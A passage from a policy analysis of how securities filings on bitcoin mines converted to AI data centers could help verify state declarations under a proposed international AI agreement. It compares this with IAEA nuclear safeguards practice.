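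A private miner converting a 20 MW hall with its own money would have much less reason to publicize it, so Crusoe's openness about Abilene is a poor guide to how much private companies disclose about small conversions. Crusoe's history also shows why it is risky to track company names instead of sites, since a former miner's new AI data center may be hundreds of miles from its old mines.

### Mines that belong to a state

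A government that mines bitcoin has no outside shareholders to inform, and it may prefer to keep its earnings and power use private. Outsiders often learn about its mining from a foreign partner. The table covers three countries where the state owns mines or is closely involved in them.

| Country | Who owns the mines | Main public evidence | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan | The state's investment company, Druk Holding and Investments; Bitdeer also has large mines there | Bitdeer's reports and a Canadian company's announcement | Planned at a new site |
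| Ethiopia | Private and foreign miners, with a state investment company seeking stakes | Estimates of hashrate | Only possible |
| United Arab Emirates | State-linked companies, some with foreign partners | A US-listed partner's reports and estimates of hashrate | Under way in new data centers; only possible at the mines |

Bhutan has the most definite AI plan. On June 20, 2026, the authority that runs Gelephu Mindfulness City, a special administrative region on the Indian border, signed a letter of intent with SATO, a small listed Canadian company. Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) reports that the letter reserves 100 MW of hydroelectric power for an AI campus, which would start at 5 MW and could grow to 500 MW. Both sides hope to sign final contracts within a year.

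The project may never happen. SATO needs financing and board approval, and it reported falling revenue and a net loss for the first quarter of 2026. Its only existing site is a 20 MW bitcoin mine in Québec, which it is converting to AI. The Bhutanese campus would be new, so outsiders can't infer from it whether the state will put AI chips in its own mines. But the public learned of the project within three weeks of the signing, at a stage when American rules would not have required a listed company to file a Form 8-K.

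Ethiopia's mines had about 23 EH/s of hashrate in mid-2026, up 35% in a year, largely because of cheap electricity from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The government stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025. Philpot describes mining there as increasingly state-led, because Ethiopian Investment Holdings, the government's investment company, is seeking direct stakes in new facilities. A government that supplies the power, issues the permits and owns part of the facility could switch a mine to AI without signing a contract that outsiders would see, though it would have more trouble getting good network links and AI chips.

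Some of the bitcoin mining in the United Arab Emirates became publicly known through MARA, a listed American miner. In 2023 MARA announced that it would own 20% of a 250 MW mining venture in Abu Dhabi, with a local partner holding the rest. MARA would probably have to tell its shareholders if the venture converted a large mine to AI, but it can't report on mines in which it has no stake. The country is already building AI data centers openly, such as Khazna's in Ajman, and the state-linked company Core42 rents space for AI in New York.

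The country's hashrate fell 12% in the year to mid-2026. Philpot attributes this to the poor economics of mining, which had begun to affect even government-supported operators. That is probably right, but the hashrate would have fallen in much the same way if an owner had switched off the machines to make room for AI.

Even an increase in hashrate can be hard to interpret. Venezuela reaffirmed its ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in a single quarter. A specialist cited by Philpot thinks the state does most of the country's mining and exempts itself from the crackdown. But analysts can't tell from hashrate whether the state installed new machines or found more power for its old ones, so they have little chance of telling whether a government has replaced some of its mining machines with AI chips.

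### What is left of mining in China

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining briefly removed about half the network's computing power, which fell to 57.5 EH/s that June. Miners moved their machines abroad, many of them to the United States, and the network had almost fully recovered by December, according to TheEnergyMag.

Some mining continued in China or returned there. In October 2025, another issue of TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) cited an estimate of 145 EH/s, or 14% of the world total, amid rumors of police raids on miners in the Xinjiang region. A decline followed raids in December, and analysts cited by ForkLog linked the two. By mid-2026 the estimate had fallen to 115 EH/s, still the third highest in the world. At 15 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, those machines would need 1.7 to 3.5 GW.

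Owners of illegal mines have good reason to hide them, so no public list shows where this power is. But most of these mines are probably poor candidates for large AI projects. AI data centers are legal in China and local governments compete to attract them, so a company with enough chips to fill one can usually apply for power openly. A small AI site in a former mine is more plausible, and it would look the same in the mining estimates as a mine that the police had shut.

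### Studying Huawei's Horinger site from outside

Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can learn without investor filings. Huawei is private, owned through an employee shareholding scheme, and makes its own AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, combined satellite images with Huawei's documents and estimates of its chip sales.

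| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| When did work begin? | Satellite images and an official ceremony | October 2023 |
| Which buildings are for AI? | Cooling equipment on the roofs | Four completed buildings |
| How much IT power can they support? | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 MW |
| Are they running? | Moving fans, water vapor and parked cars | Three of the four |
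| How many AI chips are running? | Estimated Huawei sales | About 113,000 |
| Who uses the chips? | – | Unknown, but probably a range of customers |

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its buildings had few cooling towers on their roofs, and one had no visible cooling equipment. A building with so little cooling is unlikely to contain many AI servers. Huawei's documents also describe servers at the campus that the company designed mainly for training and running large AI models.

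The researchers looked for colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans to find out which buildings were working. Satellites can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves colored traces in the image. One image also showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. These are good signs that a building is operating, but they don't show how heavily anyone is using the chips.

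Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) adjusts its power estimate for unused racks by multiplying each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 MW to 216 MW, including 170 MW for the three already running. A building at Horinger could be much fuller or emptier than the local average.

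Estimating the number of chips was harder. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed whichever chips it had been selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that it installed about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Core Scientific's managers, by contrast, told investors roughly how many GPUs their customers had.

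The study is better evidence that satellites can reconstruct a site's history than that they provide early warning. Land clearing began 20 months before the first building was running in June 2025, so someone watching Horinger could have noticed a large project well in advance. But Epoch AI published its detailed report in November 2026, 17 months after that building opened. Horinger was also unusually easy to study. Huawei's huge new buildings, put up where villages had stood, would attract far more attention than a refitted mining hall, and Epoch AI obtained seven high-resolution images of them.

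Chinese public records helped date the most recent of the four buildings. Around September 23, 2026, a local government announced that the building had completed an official acceptance filing, which it called a critical step toward operation. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and estimated an opening date of December 22. The notice therefore provided some of the information that a listed American miner would give in a construction update.

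Other Chinese announcements are harder to use. One report suggests that Horinger could eventually have 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats that expansion as unconfirmed and found only one new building under construction in August 2026. Official totals can also be ambiguous. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives Inner Mongolia's computing capacity as 363,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), nearly four times the total two years earlier. The chips running at Horinger supply about 44% of that capacity if the figure refers to 8-bit calculations, but only about 22% if it refers to 16-bit calculations, which these chips do about half as fast.

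Investor filings do cover some large AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese data centers are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One of them, in Ulanqab, belongs to VNET, which is listed on Nasdaq and reports to the SEC as a foreign company.

### Learning about a private site from its partners

A private company's project can become public knowledge if any important partner is listed. Core Scientific, which was listed, announced its first conversion contracts with CoreWeave in June 2024, nearly ten months before CoreWeave's own shares began trading. Anyone who had waited for CoreWeave's prospectus, the detailed document a company issues before selling shares to the public, would have missed most of the early warning.

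If a private operator later lists its shares in the US, its filings can help reconstruct earlier conversions. The prospectus must describe the business and include audited accounts, and the company generally has to file its material contracts. But it can first submit a draft to the SEC confidentially and need only publish it 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares, when a converted mine might already be full of AI chips.

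Suppliers' filings usually contain less about individual sites. A US-listed company must disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but accounting rules don't require it to name the customer. A chipmaker's accounts could therefore show a huge chip purchase without identifying the buyer or where the chips went. A small electrical contractor might disclose more, because one data center could matter enough to its shareholders to require a separate announcement.

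Bond documents are less useful when the borrower is private. Unlike Core Scientific, a private company has no public shareholders to inform, so it can limit its bond sales to large institutions and keep the documents on a password-protected website. Reporters and analysts sometimes obtain them, but outsiders cannot count on access.

Partial ownership can also hide conversions. If a listed company owns 20% of a mine, it may report only its share of the profits. It might also sell that stake just before the conversion starts, leaving only a private partner, which doesn't have to publish anything.

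### How a site drops out of view

The simplest way for a conversion to drop out of public filings is for the owner to sell the site to a private company, as TeraWulf has reportedly agreed to do with its share of Abernathy. How visible a site is after a sale depends mostly on what the buyer discloses. When SWI bought into Genesis, for example, private mines became partly visible. But SWI manages about €10 billion of assets, so a small conversion at one of the 15 sites might be too minor for it to report separately.

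A merger between a landlord and its tenant could hide more information. If Core Scientific's shareholders had accepted CoreWeave's offer in October 2025, Core Scientific would have stopped publishing its own financial reports, which were the first to disclose the construction delays. Its hosting contracts with CoreWeave would have become internal. CoreWeave would still have reported to the SEC, but it could have reported Denton and Marble together with all its other data centers.

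A miner can also go private, which means a small group of owners buys all the shares and removes them from the stock exchange. The buyout would normally produce a last round of detailed documents, because the other shareholders need information before they vote on it or sell. Afterward, the company can generally stop filing with the SEC if it has fewer than 300 registered shareholders and no public bonds that still require reports. It would then not have to file a Form 8-K if it signed an AI tenant.

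## Could filings serve to check what a state declares under an AI agreement?

Filings could catch a state that carelessly leaves AI sites off its declaration, but not one that deliberately puts its secret sites under privately held companies. They could also give other states an early list of mines to watch, often months before there are any AI chips to declare. No AI agreement requiring such declarations is in force, so the evidence comes from published proposals, the miners' record so far and nuclear inspections, where inspectors already compare states' declarations with public information.

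### What would a state have to declare?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building AI far smarter than people, has written one of the most detailed drafts of an AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly below the scale of leading models in mid-2025.

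Each state would have 120 days to give a central technical body a register of every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and (where available) serial numbers of its chips. The state would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One Nvidia rack of 72 B200 chips has about eleven times their computing power, so almost any converted mining hall would exceed the threshold.

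But this register covers only chips. A mine under conversion has no AI chips yet, so a state could truthfully leave it out. The draft requires at least 14 days' warning of a chip transfer, so the first official notice might come when someone planned to move chips there. Listed miners have typically opened their first AI capacity 9 to 15 months after announcing a signed deal, so a Form 8-K announcing the deal could precede the official notice by most of a year.

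As a possible remedy, an earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests that states may also need to register data centers that have no AI chips but could be repurposed for AI. The threshold might be 1 MW, roughly enough for 1,000 H100s. The report notes that "data center" could be defined broadly, perhaps including bitcoin mines. The drawback is that the register could have tens of thousands of entries.

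Scher and Thiergart would still rely mainly on tracking the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Searching for buildings is harder because developers may be able to train one model across many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

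### Where do company documents fit in?

Several of the main proposals include open-source information, meaning anything publicly available. This covers securities filings, although no main proposal appears to discuss them by name. Scher and colleagues list open-source information among the ways to find existing chips, alongside sales records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives public information a smaller role. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to be able to verify compliance by itself if fully developed. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside the chips to monitor network traffic and physical measurements such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence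 work.

The 15 supplements to these layers include open-source information, financial audits and statements from data-center suppliers. Baker and colleagues consider the supplements too narrow or too easy to evade to be sufficient alone. But avoiding one check can expose a cheater to another. In their example, a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites may need one of the few companies experienced in such work, whose employees could report it. Similarly, a state could keep a conversion out of filings by using an owner, a tenant and lenders that all had no duty to disclose it, but it would then have fewer companies to choose from.

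*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) comes closest to discussing filings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and ask when each kind of check would stop working as violations require less computing. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites can usually find an undisguised site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 MW, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. Smaller sites also leave fewer public documents, including company documents, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

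Filings may also help show where AI chips are, which chip tracking can't fully do. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located far fewer in particular data centers. Hosting contracts can add to sales records, which show who bought the chips, by showing where a buyer is renting space.

Filings can also help where physical evidence is ambiguous. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none has secretly become a data center, because smelters use comparable amounts of power. TeraWulf's plans for the Hawesville smelter make such a conversion seem less far-fetched, though TeraWulf announced them openly. A bitcoin mine could hide a data center at least as well. US government analysts had identified 137 mining sites in the country by 2024, with an estimated capacity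 of 10,275 MW. Inspectors can't easily tell a mine from an AI data center by its electricity use, but they can if a filing discloses a lease with an AI company.

A state also seems more likely to hide a data center in a disguised industrial site than on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that power and cooling would be manageable underwater but that repairs would be a severe problem. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 H100s, and technicians could not reach inside a sealed capsule even to reseat a cable.

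### Matching the filings to the declaration

An analyst would start by listing every site that appears in filings, with its address, owner, tenant, megawatts, promised opening date and the date of each document. The list should have one row per site, because companies often announce the same project several times. The analyst would then look for each site in the state's declaration, matching by location first, since owners and company names change. Bitfarms became Keel, for example, and TeraWulf's Cayuga site appears to have become Lake Hawkeye.

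Many sites won't match, usually for innocent reasons.

| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A site in the filings isn't declared | It has no AI chips yet | The next report of billable capacity, or photographs of the cooling equipment |
| The filing gives 100 MW and the declaration 70 MW | One is gross power and the other is critical IT load | Both figures from the state |
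| A promised site never appears in the declaration | The owner cancelled or postponed it | A Form 8-K ending the contract, or bare ground |
| Two sites in the filings match one declared site | The site has changed its name | The address or the subsidiary that owns it |
| A small site isn't declared | It is below the agreement's threshold | Chip delivery records |

A state doesn't need to explain why a declared site is missing from filings, because the site may belong to a private company or the deal may have been too small to report.

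The analyst can also compare the number of declared chips with the power stated in the filing. By Epoch AI's formula, 70 MW of critical IT load could supply about 33,500 B200s. If the state declared only 15,000, the hall might be half empty, as Denton's halls were at the end of 2025, or the other chips might be missing from the declaration. A half-empty hall is quite likely in the month it opens but much less likely a year later.

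The next step is to ask the state about whatever remains. Under the draft agreement, the coalition's Executive Council could request more information. Filings have an advantage over secret intelligence here, because a country that raises a question can show everyone its evidence without exposing a spy or a satellite's capabilities. Countries without spies or satellites can also read filings.

Suppose the state replies that the site is still a bitcoin mine. Baker and colleagues point out that cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can check its results quickly and with near-certainty. The owner could provide a record of successful guesses to show that mining machines had been working.

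That would not be enough to clear the site, because the guesses could have come from machines at another mine. Inspectors would also need to know which mining machines the owner has, since more efficient machines leave more power for AI chips. A 100 MW mine would produce about 3.3 EH/s with old machines that use 30 joules per trillion guesses. Recent machines that use 15 joules could produce the same amount with 50 MW, so an owner who passed them off as old ones could use the other 50 MW for AI.

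If questions don't settle the matter, the last step is a challenge inspection. The draft agreement would give inspectors access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country could face at most 20 of these inspections a year, so using them on halls that were merely late would leave fewer for other sites.

A bigger problem with the draft's procedure is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would keep inspectors out but would still be informative. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume it indicated a violation, as they can in nuclear nonproliferation.

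### How many omitted sites would filings expose?

Suppose a country has 100 converted mines with AI chips running. Listed companies own 40 of them, somewhat more than their real share of bitcoin mining, and have disclosed 36 of those (90%). The filings also contain 14 entries that add no working AI sites, because the projects are late or cancelled or the entries are duplicates, so an analyst would start with 50 entries.

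The country declares 90 sites and omits ten. If it omitted them at random, perhaps through poor record-keeping, filings would expose 36% of them on average, or about four. If it chose to omit only private sites, filings would expose none.

| Result | Ten sites omitted at random | Ten private sites omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the filings | 50 | 50 |
| Entries that match the declaration | 32 | 36 |
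| Mismatches with an innocent cause | 14 | 14 |
| Omissions exposed | 4 | 0 |
| Omissions missed | 6 | 10 |

In the first case there are 18 mismatches, and only four are real omissions. Suppose later filings and satellite photographs explain 11 of the innocent ones. The analyst asks the state about the other seven. It explains three, admits to two omissions and disputes the last two, so the coalition needs only two inspections. Without the sorting, it might have used 18 of its 20 inspections for the year, 14 of them on sites with nothing to declare.

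In the second case, an analyst doing the same work can explain every mismatch, and the country looks honest. The analyst could correctly report that all 36 disclosed sites matched, but would be wrong to conclude that the declaration was complete.

Filings are better at showing that a declaration has errors than at finding all of them. If three randomly chosen sites are missing from a declaration, the chance that at least one appears in the filings is about 74%. The chance rises to 90% with five missing sites and 99% with ten. Finding one missing site could justify a closer look at the whole declaration, including the private sites.

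The check looks better when measured by power, because listed companies may have the larger sites. If the 40 listed sites averaged 150 MW and the 60 private ones 30 MW, the disclosed sites would have 69% of the total power. But one 30 MW site could hold about 14,000 B200s, with the computing power of 36,000 H100s. Under the draft agreement's assumptions, those chips could exceed the limit on training runs in about eight hours, so missing even one small site could matter.

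A government that wants to cheat can read the filings before deciding what to omit. In the example, that leaves it the 60 private sites and the four that listed owners haven't disclosed. Filings help against a deliberate cheater mainly by ruling out the other 36 as safe hiding places. The government can't withdraw a contract that thousands of investors have already read, even if the owner later sells the site to a private company. Inspectors could therefore spend less time searching the listed companies' sites and more on the mines that nobody has to report on.

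### Could the state influence the filings?

If officials compiled a state's declaration partly from the filings, which is easier than surveying every mine, a match between the two is weak evidence that the declaration is complete. All 36 disclosed sites would appear in it whether or not the officials had tried to find the rest.

Documents published after the declaration are a better test. A state that submitted its declaration in March 2026, for example, couldn't have copied the site-by-site figures in Core Scientific's April bond exhibit, so a match would have been more convincing. The draft agreement's 90-day updates would allow regular comparisons of this kind.

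A government can also keep information out of filings. In the United States, Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act forbids companies to include classified information in their reports to the SEC. The company must instead file a statement from the responsible agency saying that the information is classified or that its status is undecided. A reader who noticed the statement might learn that something was missing, but not necessarily where it was.

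The government can use this rule to hide only some sites. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Information about a data center leased to the military could easily qualify. A lease between a miner and a private AI company would be much harder to classify, unless the AI company was working for the government.

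Section 13(b)(3) of the same act may be more troubling. It lets the head of a national-security agency, acting with presidential authority, direct a company in writing to cooperate in a secret matter. The company is not liable for actions it takes under that directive if they violate the act's requirements to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Each directive must set out the specific facts and expires after a year unless the agency renews it. The agency sends an annual summary to the intelligence committees of Congress, but not to the public.

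The section doesn't expressly excuse a company from lying to investors or failing to file a Form 8-K. But it could weaken the accounts as independent evidence, because spending on a secret site might not appear where a reader would expect it. China also protects such information. Its rules, which took effect in 2023, require companies listing abroad to get official approval before they disclose documents containing state secrets.

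Governments can also influence a company informally, because they grant power connections and permits and may be a miner's largest potential customer. If a government quietly asks a miner to leave a site out of its next report, the miner has to weigh that request against the risk of being sued.

The threat of a lawsuit helps deter false statements. If a company told investors that a site was still mining bitcoin when it was full of AI chips, it could face claims under Rule 10b-5, and its executives might not want to take that risk as a favor to an official. The threat is much weaker when the company says nothing. Shareholders also need to have lost money to have a claim, and a secret contract that pays well might raise the share price when it became public, leaving few of them with a reason to sue. If someone did sue, the US government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence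 out of court, which can end a case.

On balance, lawsuits make it risky for a government to plant false information in a listed company's filings, but they do much less to stop it from getting the company to leave something out. Having many parties to a deal may be a stronger safeguard. Lake Mariner involves a landlord, a tenant, a guarantor, bondholders and an AI developer, and a government would have to keep all of them quiet. A small mine converted with its owner's money might involve only two companies.

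### Do open countries give away more than their rivals?

Filings would reveal far more about the United States than about China, because most of the large listed miners trade on American exchanges and anyone in the world can read their reports for free. China's government could learn about Lake Mariner from a Form 8-K, while American researchers had to study Horinger from outside.

An American negotiator could reasonably object to a system that relied on this difference, because it would give China an easy way to check American declarations without giving the United States an equivalent one. It could also direct suspicion at the wrong country. In the worked example, the filings produced 14 innocent mismatches, while a country with no listed miners would have had none. Ranking countries by their number of unexplained sites would therefore penalize disclosure. Companies might respond by going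 private, and governments might respond by classifying more information.

The objection has limits, though, because American companies already publish these documents for their investors, and China can read them with or without an agreement. Using them as a cross-check would add little to what the United States already reveals. It could even help the United States, since other countries have more reason to believe a declaration when evidence the government didn't write supports it. Some Chinese companies also publish filings, either with the SEC, as VNET does, or with the Hong Kong exchange.

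Under the draft agreement, every country would also report much more than any filing contains, including the location and number of its chips. If both sides provided that information and admitted inspectors, the difference in their stock markets would matter less. It would matter most in a weak agreement with few inspections, where filings might provide much of the evidence about one side and almost none about the other.

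The better arguments seem to favor using filings without formally scoring them. Inspectors could ask a country with few listed companies for comparable records, such as power contracts, building permits and equipment orders. These would be less independent than American filings if the state supplied them, so that country might also need to accept more inspections. Negotiators would have to agree on how many more inspections, and none of the main proposals appears to offer a formula.

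### What nuclear inspectors do with public information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has faced a similar problem for decades. Under its standard agreements, it must verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA 2013). Completeness is harder to verify because inspectors have to look for things that nobody has told them about.

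The IAEA compares three kinds of information, according to its *Information collection and evaluation*: what the state provides, what inspectors and analysts find through their own work, and other relevant information, including open sources. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) write that the agency built comprehensive systems for collecting open-source information after 1997, when it introduced the additional protocol, a stronger form of inspection agreement. Its sources include news reports, scientific papers and commercial databases, so using company filings to check compliance with an AI agreement would not be a radical step.

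In 2004 the IAEA noticed that publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority pointed to nuclear work that Egypt hadn't reported. The agency asked for an explanation and sent inspectors. Egypt acknowledged that it should have reported some material and experiments, and attributed the failures to differing interpretations of its obligations. The IAEA described the case in a February 2005 report to its board.

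The agency followed much the same procedure as the one for matching filings. It found a public document that didn't fit the declaration, asked about it and then inspected. The publications gave the agency a specific question to ask, but they didn't prove that Egypt wanted a weapon, just as an undeclared hosting contract wouldn't prove that a state was training a banned model. Some of the work was many years old by then, so the case is better evidence that public documents can expose an omission than that they can do so quickly.

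Other important discoveries depended on secret intelligence. Scher and colleagues cite Iran's undeclared enrichment work, where member states gave the IAEA satellite images and documents, and North Korea's undeclared plutonium production, where intelligence led the agency to demand a special inspection. Baker and colleagues write that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. An AI inspectorate that depended on filings and other public sources would probably miss the most carefully hidden sites.

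Even with all its sources, the IAEA often can't rule out undeclared activity. In 2024, 137 of the states with comprehensive inspection agreements also had additional protocols in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could vouch only for the material the state had declared. It lacked enough evidence to say that nothing was missing in those states, which doesn't mean they were cheating.

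Uranium and plutonium can leave particles that nuclear inspectors can identify in a laboratory years later, even after the owner has cleaned the building, but an AI chip leaves no comparable trace once it is removed. A dated hosting contract might then be among the few remaining signs that the chips had been there, and it would give inspectors a reason to ask where they had gone.
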